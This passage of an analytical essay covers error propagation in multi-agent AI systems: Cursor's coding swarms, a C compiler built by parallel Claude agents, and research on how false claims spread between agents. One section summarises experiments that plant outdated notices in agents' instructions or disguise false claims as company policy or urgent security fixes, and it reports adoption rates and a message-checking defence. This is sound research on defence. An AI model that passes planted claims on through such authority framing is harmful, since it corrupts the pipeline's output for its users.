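Design errors are even harder to repair in small steps. Lin says the first simple version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and he blames his own instructions. A self-described browser expert, replying to wilsonzlin, criticised the later version more harshly, saying the loop that draws pages does not follow the web's specifications, the design document behind it is nonsense, and no real browser engine could be built on it. This is one person's judgement, but a falling count of compiler messages would not reveal this kind of error.

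The one attempt to measure the code's quality, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), gives it 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The company estimates that changing such code takes about four times as long as changing a system that scores four. If repairs slowed by the same factor, the steady state in the earlier illustration would rise from 50 open errors to 800.

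I would not put much weight on the exact scores. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced them, and it calibrated its estimate of repair times on systems that people maintain, whereas agents may find other things difficult. The tool also analyses the code without running it, so it doesn't measure how many errors the browser contains. Still, its result agrees with the complaint about the design, and tightly connected code could plausibly let a change in one place cause errors elsewhere.

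Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the critic, embedding-shapes, also built a browser, working with a single agent for three days. It has 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1.6 million in FastRender. It displayed Willison's site almost correctly, apart from a missing image, and he found its code fairly readable. It used the operating system to draw text and images, but no outside Rust packages.

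This comparison weakens the argument that the swarm had to tolerate errors to work quickly, although it isn't controlled, because the small browser attempted far less and a skilled programmer directed its development throughout. More commits per hour justify some errors only if the commits contribute something. The swarm produced about 80 times as much code, but most of it was apparently unnecessary for the basic task of displaying a page.

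### The second test, on SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor returned to a task that its old swarm had struggled with. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company gave the old swarm and a redesigned one the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database engine, and told them to build all of SQLite in Rust. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet.

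Lin graded the results with sqllogictest, a set of millions of database queries with known correct answers. The agents did not know it existed, so they could not write code just to pass it. After each run, people at Cursor also checked the code and the record of the run for cheating. This is a much better test than the browser had, because it measures what the program does, not just whether it compiles.

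Both swarms ran with four combinations of models and the same time limit. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, while the old swarm passed between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination, and all four of its databases later reached 100%. The table below includes two costs from Cursor's chart, which The Decoder reproduced in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

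| Planner and worker models | Cost | Lines of engine code, new swarm | Lines of engine code, old swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for both | $10,565 | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4.5 for both | $1,928 | not stated | not stated; Cursor paused the run |
| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 4,645 | 19,013, at 97% of the tests |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 9,908 | 64,305 |

With Fable 5 as planner, the old swarm also passed every test in the end, but it needed more than six times as much code. The two combinations with Composer 2.5, an inexpensive model, did no worse than the run with GPT-5.5 in both roles. The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, while the Composer workers in the Opus 4.8 run cost $411 in total. This fits the idea that a swarm can tolerate workers that make more mistakes, but Composer 2.5 may not make more, since The Decoder describes it as about as good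 as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

The difference was most dramatic with Grok 4.5. The old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. It also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents have changed the same part of a file and somebody has to decide which change to keep. The conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor paused the run. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand over its full four hours and passed 80% of the tests. (*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, an outside commentary discussed below, wrongly attributes the 70,000 conflicts to the browser.)

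Lin reports that the worst file in the old run had 7,771 conflicts, from 1,173 different agents, while the worst file in the new run had 47. The old swarm also spread its code over 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database query language, because planners had duplicated each other's work. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

In January, Lin told Willison that most commits to the browser did not cause conflicts, but on SQLite the old swarm had more conflicts than commits. Both may be true, since the old Grok run averaged 34,000 commits an hour, far above the stated peak for the browser, and made them to a much smaller program. So a swarm that looks stable on one project, at one speed and with one model, may not be stable when any of these changes.

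### What Cursor changed

Lin lists a number of problems with the old swarm and a remedy for each.

**Duplicate designs.** Two planners unaware of each other would build the same thing in different ways. Cursor used only new instructions to prevent these errors at the source. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to others, and ensure that no two parts of the project decide the same question.

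Sometimes two planners knew about each other but disagreed about the design, so they kept undoing each other's changes. Merging their files could not resolve the disagreement. Agents now write their decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the affected code through those references.

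A worker that ran into a merge conflict had to stop and understand another worker's change, but it usually either overwrote that change or gave up its own. Either way, the swarm lost work. Agents then had to redo it and could cause more conflicts, which may explain part of the acceleration. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict for all the workers involved. This reverses Cursor's position in January, when Lin had removed the integrator partly because workers could supposedly handle conflicts themselves. Unlike the integrator, the neutral agent steps in only when changes conflict, so most commits don't have to wait for it.

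Some files grew too large because many agents each added a little code to them and no agent was responsible for keeping them small. Workers can now report such a file, and the system blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it up. This block is deliberate and affects only one file, whereas under the old rule requiring correct commits, one mistake could stop every agent.

Agents tended to leave core code alone even when it needed to change, perhaps out of a habit learned from working with people on existing projects. Cursor now lets an agent break things on purpose. The agent makes a small change to the core code and leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that depended on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters the failure reads the comment and updates its own part.

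In this last arrangement, broken commits are a way to distribute work. In the browser swarm, an agent that found an error had to work out what had happened, and many agents attempted the same repair. With the new rule, each error comes with an explanation, and each agent repairs only the code it is responsible for. But the rule depends on the compiler flagging every place that needs an update. If an agent changes a number's unit from seconds to milliseconds but not its type, everything still compiles and the other agents get no warning.

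In the February account of the browser, errors did not build up. In July, Lin wrote that errors do accumulate in long runs with many agents, and that the swarm needs to correct small mistakes before other agents build on them. Cursor tried reviewers that saw a worker's entire transcript, only its output, or only the code as a whole, as well as reviewers that ran on different models. No type of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers that make different mistakes can catch what the others miss. Lin suspects these reviews did much to keep quality up, and notes that they cost far less than the work they check.

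Cursor also wrote its own version control system, which records and combines commits, and gave the agents a shared folder of notes called the Field Guide. Every new agent receives the guide's index. Agents decide what to put in the guide, within a line limit, and the most useful entries describe surprises that would otherwise slow down the next agent. Lin calls the results promising but early.

### How much the SQLite runs prove

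The drop from 70,000 conflicts to under a thousand overstates the improvement in coordination. The old swarm had roughly one conflict per commit. At a seventieth of the pace, the new one would have made about 1,900 commits in four hours, so its conflicts could have been as frequent as one for every two commits. Per commit, then, the certain improvement is only about a factor of two, although the real one may be larger. Most of the drop comes from the fact that the new swarm made far fewer commits. That is an achievement too, if most of the old commits were wasted effort, as Lin believes. It is different from tolerating errors at high speed, however. (Lin says that the new system peaks at about 1,000 commits per second, but nothing like that happened in this run.)

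Conflicts are also only a proxy for errors. The version control system detects a conflict immediately, and an agent may resolve it without causing an error. Two agents can also introduce contradictory code in different files without any conflict. Cursor counted the conflicts that had occurred, not the ones that were still unresolved. A rising rate of new conflicts is a bad sign, but Lin doesn't report how many compiler errors or wrong results were open at any time. The central claim about the browser is that open errors stay at a low and steady level, and Cursor didn't measure this on SQLite.

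Lin appears to report one run of each swarm per combination of models, with no estimate of how much the results would vary across repeated runs. He warns that agents chose different strategies, so some scored badly for hours and then rose suddenly, and that trends mean more than scores at a particular moment. The new swarm won in all four cases, which makes chance a poor explanation for the overall result but is much weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

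Cursor changed so many things at once that we also cannot tell which of them helped. Most of the improvement might come from the neutral merge agent, the instructions to planners, or the reviews. Running the new swarm several times, with a different component removed each time, would show how much each one contributes. Without those results, anyone who doesn't copy the whole design has to guess which parts to keep.

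The most important caveat may be in a footnote in Lin. He had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the strongest model, but it was more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording than the others and went into "runaway spirals" unlike anything they had produced. He used GPT-5.5 instead, because he had no time to adjust the instructions and adjusting them for one model would have made the comparison unfair. That was reasonable for comparing swarms, but it means the four successful combinations leave out a fifth that failed. The new swarm's stability also depends on how a particular model responds to its instructions, so switching to a newer model can apparently make a stable swarm unstable.

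A score of 100% also covers only part of what a database does. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that sqllogictest checks query results but not crash recovery, complex concurrent use, or the locks that keep separate programs from damaging the same file. Cursor published the code of one further run, in which Opus 4.8 did everything. That code has about 200,000 lines and 5,650 tests of its own, but it lacks a command-line tool, and several programs cannot safely use one database at the same time. Lin graded that run only informally, so outsiders still cannot inspect the code behind any of the four scores. He also does not define "engine code", so those 200,000 lines are hard to compare with the few thousand in the table.

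It may take a great many tests to make hidden errors rare. *Building sqlite with a small swarm*, an account of a similar project with Claude, Codex and Gemini, suggests as a guess that about 9,200 test cases, the number available for a well-known port of an HTML library, might be enough to make counterexamples hard to find by hand. By that standard, the millions of queries in sqllogictest are ample for the behaviour they cover, but they don't catch errors in other behaviour.

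### A C compiler built behind a gate

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made nearly the opposite choice from Cursor in a project published in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a C compiler in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

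With no planners, each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by saving a small text file with the task's name, which acted as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git made the second one choose again. Locks failed at Cursor, but they probably worked here because each task had its own file, so agents did not have to wait for access to a single one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could resolve them.

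Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, reasoning that agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, so flawed tests would lead them to solve the wrong one. Agents would spend hours on complete test runs, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples, which together covered all the tests.

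Near the end of Carlini's project, agents began to break existing functions almost every time they added a new one. Carlini added an automatic gate that tested new commits and was meant to block any that broke working code. At Cursor's scale, a strict rule of this kind had brought the swarm to a standstill. But Carlini's agents completed only about six sessions an hour, so even if each session produced several commits, the gate had minutes to test each one. Whether a pipeline has to tolerate broken commits depends largely on how much time it has to test each commit.

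All 16 agents did get stuck when they tried to compile Linux. While they were fixing separate failed tests, each could work on its own error, but compiling Linux was one large task, so every agent ran into the same error, fixed it, and overwrote the others' repairs. Much the same happened at Cursor when many workers tried to fix one broken commit. Carlini solved this by having his harness compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the error was not in the files given to the new compiler, and if it failed, the harness could narrow those files down. The agents could then work on different errors again. Some errors appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those took a further search through pairs.

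The gate could not make the agents better at repairs. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining weaknesses, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. One remaining weakness involves the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on some processors, which must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part. A gate can keep the code from getting worse, but the project stops improving when most repairs cause another error.

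*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini himself was more cautious, rating the code as reasonable but well below expert work. He warns that when nobody supervises the agents, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

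## How errors pass between agents under different forms of coordination

The coding agents at Cursor and in Carlini's project affected one another mainly through shared code, where a compiler caught many of their mistakes. In other pipelines, agents send each other search results, summaries and plans, and a false statement in these doesn't trigger an error. The damage it does depends on how many agents read it and what they do with it.

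### The gain of a handoff

Suppose the researcher in the copper example finds a price in dollars per pound but labels it as dollars per tonne. The analyst may reject the figure and ask for another, or correct it by multiplying by about 2,205. Or it may repeat the figure in a table, or use it to calculate that copper lost more than 99.9% of its value in a week.

When an agent repeats another agent's error, the copy is about as easy to find as the original, because a reviewer can still compare the figure with its source. Errors derived from a mistake are harder to trace. For example, if a researcher agent reports a wrong price and an analyst agent computes a trend from it, the writer agent may receive only the trend. If the researcher later corrects the price, the trend stays wrong until the analyst recomputes it.

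The gain of a handoff is the average number of further errors that one error causes among the agents that receive it. If two agents read a faulty output and each adopts the error (repeats it or builds on it) with a probability of 0.3, the gain is 0.6. These 0.6 errors cause another 0.36 at the next handoff, and so on. With a constant gain g:

total errors = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

For a gain of 0.6, this comes to 2.5 errors in all. With four readers the gain is 1.2, so each generation of errors is larger than the one before until the workflow ends. The balance model has the same threshold, each error causing one more, but it applies to errors counted over time instead of over handoffs.

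| Readers of each output | Gain | Errors after 5 handoffs | Errors after 10 handoffs | Errors in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 32 | no limit |

An error's gain is the average number of new errors it directly causes in later outputs. Whether the gain is above or below 1 matters less in a short workflow. After five handoffs, a gain of 1.2 produces only about twice as many erroneous outputs in total as a gain of 0.9. A gain below 1 also doesn't guarantee a correct product. In a chain, each output has one reader, so if that reader adopts an error with probability 0.9, the gain is 0.9. The error cannot multiply, but it still has a 66% chance of reaching the end of a chain with four handoffs.

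### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. They draw the pipeline as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β. It drops the claim with probability δ, because it forgets it, notices the mistake or checks another source.

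If s(i) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in one round, the probability in the next round is:

(1 − δ) × s(i) + (1 − s(i)) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s(j)) over all agents j that i reads]

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but adopted it now, which happens if at least one attempt to pass the claim on succeeds. The product is correct only if these attempts succeed or fail independently.

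While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If every agent has the same number of readers, ρ equals that number, so it is 4 when five agents all read one another. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ is 2.

Recovery matters in this model because agents repeat themselves. Take an adoption probability of 0.3 and two readers again, and let half of the agents that hold the claim drop it each round. An agent then holds the claim for two rounds on average and has two chances with each reader, which raises the gain from 0.6 to 1.2. (Dividing β × ρ by δ gives the same figure.)

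To test the model, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times per network. They used a random codeword in place of a false claim and recorded which outputs contained it.

| Network | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents reached at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

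The fitted curves typically miss the measured ones by only three or four percentage points, but this is a weak test because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match. A codeword is also not an error, so the agents had no reason to reject it. Once all five agents had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them as infected for the rest of the run, so such a run could not show recovery. The tiny values of δ are therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct real mistakes.

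The threshold also fails for one-way chains. No message in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts that the codeword will die out, but it reached 92% of the agents. The spectral radius describes messages that keep circulating, whereas a chain ends after a few handoffs. For a pipeline that runs in one direction, multiplying the adoption probabilities along the path gives a better prediction.

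### Authority and position

Xie and colleagues then tested six open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Each team had three or four agents, and several teams included a reviewer. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved into one agent's standing instructions. Every agent accepted the notice in five frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain.

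Agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions, so this is less alarming than it looks. A false claim inserted into an ordinary message instead, without any special wording, rarely reached the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT, a framework that imitates the procedures of a software company, where the claim got through in 46.7% of runs on mathematics problems. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different claims and measured different outcomes. However, presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix also raised its success rate to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI.

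The adoption probability therefore depends on how an error is presented, and can vary even within the same agent or network. Honest mistakes can also appear authoritative. If the researcher in the copper example adds "checked against the exchange's website" to a wrong price, the analyst will probably check the price less closely.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that started in the central agent always reached the whole team. Errors that started in a worker reached only 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the central agent can stop a worker's error before other agents see it. An average gain for the whole pipeline doesn't show that the central agent can be the most dangerous place for an error to start.

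Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds. They counted 1.0 rounds of contaminated output before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. These figures measure how much faulty work had accumulated, but they don't show whether the agents resisted the correction.

### Stopping claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the network unchanged and adds software to check the messages between agents. The software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence. The remaining claims are uncertain, and the software has three settings for handling them. The fastest passes them on with a warning label, the middle one verifies those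 from influential agents, and the strict one verifies them all.

Across three frameworks, and including the disguised claims, 89% of runs produced an uncontaminated result with the fastest setting and 94% with the strict one. Only 32% did when agents just reviewed their own messages before sending them. The strict setting used about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest setting and 13,000 for self-review. Results varied considerably by framework, and in LangGraph the fastest setting blocked only 58% of the claims disguised as company policy.

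The results with undisguised claims are probably more relevant to accidental errors. In MetaGPT, the strict setting lowered the share of contaminated products from an average of 21% to zero. In LangGraph, it made no clear difference. The claim got through in 8% of data analysis runs and 12% of mathematics runs without any defence, and in 7.5% of runs overall with the strict setting.

Detection barely helped unless the software also blocked the claim. With detection but no blocking, 3.1% of runs ended uncontaminated, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the system used nearly five times as many tokens.

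The defence also doesn't bring the system below the threshold in the researchers' own model. In LangGraph, the fastest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that held the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ fell to zero, so β × ρ still exceeds it, by 0.12. At that rate the number of agents that hold the claim doubles about every six rounds. The defence seems to have worked because the workflow ended before the claim could spread, and a longer workflow might need the stricter setting or repeated checks. (With so few adoptions, the fit can't determine δ precisely, so the recovery rate may not really be zero.)

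### Measuring each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each agent responds to an error, instead of using one adoption probability for all agents. Its method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added. A separate language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1, on factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

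REPA uses these pairs to estimate how errors from the original source and from other agents combine in each agent's input, and how strongly the agent's output changes in response. Multiplying the responses along a path predicts the change in the final output. If the analyst's output changes by 0.5 for every unit of change in its input, and the writer's by 0.8, an error of size 1 in the researcher's figures should change the report by 0.4. Where several paths meet, REPA adds their contributions. In the full method, each response is a four-by-four table of numbers, because one kind of error in the input can also cause another kind in the output, as when a factual error makes the output irrelevant.

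REPA treats each round of a feedback loop as a new step, so every path ends and the sum is finite even if the gain is 1 or more.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models. They ranked the conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an error, and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error without accounting for the agents in between, reached 0.47.

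Part of this advantage may come from an uneven comparison. REPA accounts for whether the error entered through the input that all agents share or through a single agent, while the regression uses one formula for both cases. Where the error enters has a large effect on the outcome by itself, so a regression with a separate formula for each case would be a fairer baseline.

REPA also predicts the ranking much better than the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. An engineer could use the method to decide which of two workflows is more fragile, but not to calculate a failure rate. Another weakness is that the model scoring the differences for the prediction test had access to the kind of error the researchers had added, although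 they told it to ignore this.

### Shared inputs and single agents

When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the shared input, final accuracy on questions that require several documents fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they put the error into one agent's input.

So the other agents usually compensated for an error that one agent received, or at least the error did not change the answer. The drop was also smaller because the questions were hard. Qwen2.5-14B answered only about a third of them correctly in the workflows with published figures, and an error can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. An error in the shared input reaches many agents at once without passing between them, so a low gain at each handoff offers little protection against it.

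The workflow strongly affected how much accuracy fell when the shared input contained an error. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages directly, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a limited number of feedback rounds. The mesh lost about four fifths of its correct answers, while the feedback workflow lost less than a fifth. A test without errors would favor the mesh, because it was slightly more accurate under normal conditions, and would miss its greater sensitivity to errors.

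Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to find faulty agents. They disabled the first agent in a workflow, so that it returned only a placeholder, and then tried to identify the faulty agent. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. The best version of REPA, which first subtracts the change an agent inherited from earlier ones, was right 77% of the time. In a related test, disabling agents lowered accuracy from about 32% to 17%, and restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%. Ordinary errors may be harder to trace, because a plausible wrong answer is much harder to recognise than a missing one.

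### Why one analysis finds linear growth

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about a single agent that makes a series of tool calls. They score each response's distortion from 0 to 1, based on missing or incorrect facts and on how far its meaning is from the correct answer. They prove that the total of these scores grows at most linearly with the number of calls and stays close to its expected value.

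The first part follows from the scoring. If no step can add more than 1, ten steps can't add more than 10, even if the distortion doubles at every step until it reaches the maximum. An agent whose responses quickly become completely wrong would also stay within the limit.

The second part uses a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Here the sequence is the best forecast of the final total, updated after each response. If no single response can change the forecast by more than a fixed amount c, a standard theorem (the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality) limits how far the final total can stray from its expected value. After T steps, it exceeds that value by more than the following margin with a probability of at most η:

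c × √(2T × ln(1/η))

The margin grows with the square root of T, so it shrinks relative to a total that grows linearly. Fan and colleagues assume that the influence of a response shrinks by a factor β at each later step (this β is not the adoption probability above) and that each response directly affects at most B later queries. These assumptions give c = 1 + α / (1 − βB), where α is at most 1 and describes how sensitive later responses are to a change.

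The fraction is the same geometric sum as in the gain example, and it requires βB to be below 1. The proof therefore assumes that the gain is below the threshold and does not show that real agents meet this condition.

The guarantee is also loose. With β = 0.7, B = 1 and α at its maximum of 1, the 95% margin for ten calls is about 33, although the total cannot exceed 10. The margin falls to half of the maximum total only after roughly 450 calls. The limits Fan and colleagues plot are tighter because they calibrated them on the measured data.

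The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tools with stored answers. Total distortion after ten calls was 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, and it continued to rise by about 0.5 per call in runs of up to 60 calls. This steady rise suggests that errors didn't compound, since later calls would then have been expected to add more distortion than earlier ones. But B was always 1, so the experiments didn't test what happens when several agents read the same faulty output.

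Two of the paper's practical claims need care. Distortion fell by 80% when the researchers scored only similarity of meaning and ignored strict agreement on facts, but this changed only the measure, not the answers. They also recommend that agents return to an authoritative source about every nine steps, because they assume a decay factor of 0.7, and 0.7 to the ninth power is below 5%. This rule measures how long an error takes to fade by itself, so a decay factor of 0.9 gives 29 steps. That is a strange basis for a schedule, since errors that last longer would seem to call for earlier checks.

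### What would reconcile the three models

Linear and exponential growth can occur in the same run. Suppose that in a team of five agents, the number holding a false claim in successive rounds is 1, 3, 5, 5 and 5. This number grows very fast at first and stops growing when all five hold the claim. The running total of wrong outputs is 1, 4, 9, 14 and 19, which rises by five each round from the third round on. Xie and colleagues report the kind of number that counts agents in each round, and Fan and colleagues report the kind that keeps a running total.

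The published parameters are also on opposite sides of the threshold. In Xie and colleagues' fully connected network, an adoption probability of 0.37 and four readers initially give 1.48 new adoptions per round. In Fan and colleagues' chains, a decay factor of 0.7 and one successor give 0.7. The comparison is rough because the two factors measure different things, but both models could be correct.

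The disagreement is about how often agents adopt ordinary mistakes. A codeword that agents have no reason to reject spreads to nearly all of them, while an error in one agent's input rarely changes the final answer in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. To settle this, researchers could take mistakes that agents made in earlier runs and insert them at different points of one pipeline. They would then count how often agents adopt the mistakes at each handoff and how often the final answer is wrong, over enough rounds to see whether the mistakes stop spreading.

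An operator can do the same on a smaller scale, but it can take hundreds of tests. If 30 of 100 readers adopt an error and each output has four readers, the estimated gain is 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 1.56. The interval includes 1, so 100 tests don't show whether errors die out or multiply. Excluding a gain of 1 would take about 320 tests, and more if agents differ or adoption depends on the kind of error.

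### Five ways to organise a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures on practical tasks:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
- The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another.
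- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk to each other.

The expanded version of the study covers 260 combinations of structure, benchmark and model. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All structures had the same tools and total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than the single agent.

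The study is best known for reporting that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold. (The figure is 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones.) The 17.2 figure can't mean that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed 53% of the time on average on the first four benchmarks in the table below, so even doubling that rate would take it past 100%.

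Both figures are still in the expanded version, but Kim and colleagues now describe them as "trace-level". This measure is the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the run records. It differs from total computing work, since independent teams used only 58% more tokens than single agents. They also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the same four benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of the time, 1.18 times the rate of single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

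The trace-level figures don't predict success well, either. Decentralised teams have a higher figure than centralised ones but did better on three of the five benchmarks with published results for both. In the study's regression, error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the other coordination measures were included (p = 0.66).

Independent agents never read each other's work, so the usual explanation of the 17.2, that mistakes cascade through the team unchecked, doesn't fit this design either. An agent's error goes straight into the combined answer because the final step doesn't compare the contributions. Each agent also has less time to get its part right.

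### Where coordination made results worse

The success rates are more informative than the amplification figures:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
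| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% | not stated |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. An error in one part need not affect the others.

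The planning tasks have no such parts. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The team's messages used up steps that the single agent spent on the task. On the planning tasks, all four kinds of team had success rates 39% to 70% below the single agent's.

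These losses can occur without any error spreading, because coordination can leave each agent with less capacity for its own work. Centralised teams used 285% more tokens than single agents, and hybrid teams used 515% more. An operator who sees a pipeline get worse after adding agents may therefore look for errors at the handoffs when the problem is how the task was divided.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, presumably because there is less room to improve. There were exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent that completed only 34% of the command-line tasks.

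Their formula picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations that they had held back for testing. But the detailed measures of coordination contribute little to its predictions of performance. The capability of the model and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out data, and adding everything else raised this to 37.3%. Some results are also less certain than the table suggests, since the two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. (The paper is inconsistent in places as well. It gives the success rate of hybrid teams on office tasks as 21% in one passage, while another implies about 62%.)

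Centralised teams failed less often than independent ones, which is consistent with the finding that a central agent stops most of its workers' errors. The study did not test what happens when the central agent is wrong, so an operator who relies on one to catch errors has to check that agent's instructions especially carefully.

### Failures that begin in the coordination itself

Many failures start with an unclear assignment or a misunderstanding between agents, rather than with a false claim, as in models of adoption. In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Their taxonomy, MAST, was developed from more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, according to Xie and colleagues, and has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Weak delegation and ambiguous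 instructions were common causes. Annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The systems studied in MAST are now old, so its frequencies may not apply to current ones, but its categories remain useful. When two agents overwrite each other's work, as they did in Carlini's project, neither has adopted a false claim, so an experiment that plants a wrong fact and tracks it through the network would miss the failure. A pipeline can therefore have a low measured gain and still fail often.

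Fault injection can cover more of these cases, because the researcher chooses what to break. *MAS-FIRE*, a framework by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), injects faults into multi-agent systems and examines how well the systems handle them. It finds that stronger models are not always more fault-tolerant.

The results of Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, had the highest accuracy in every workflow when no error was added, but it lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input contained a factual error. A model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them, so a large drop in points doesn't prove that it is more fragile. The drop does show that high accuracy on clean inputs doesn't protect a model against bad ones.

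A better model can make fewer errors of its own and yet follow other agents' instructions more faithfully, including the wrong ones. It is uncertain whether this explains the findings, but it would mean that an upgrade lowers the per-step error rate while raising the gain. Operators who replace the model in a pipeline should therefore repeat the tests with injected errors as well as the tests of normal performance.

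## Checking work at handoffs

A gate at a handoff lowers the gain because it stops some errors before the next agent can adopt them. But gates also let some faulty work through and reject some sound work, and both mistakes do harm.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect gate

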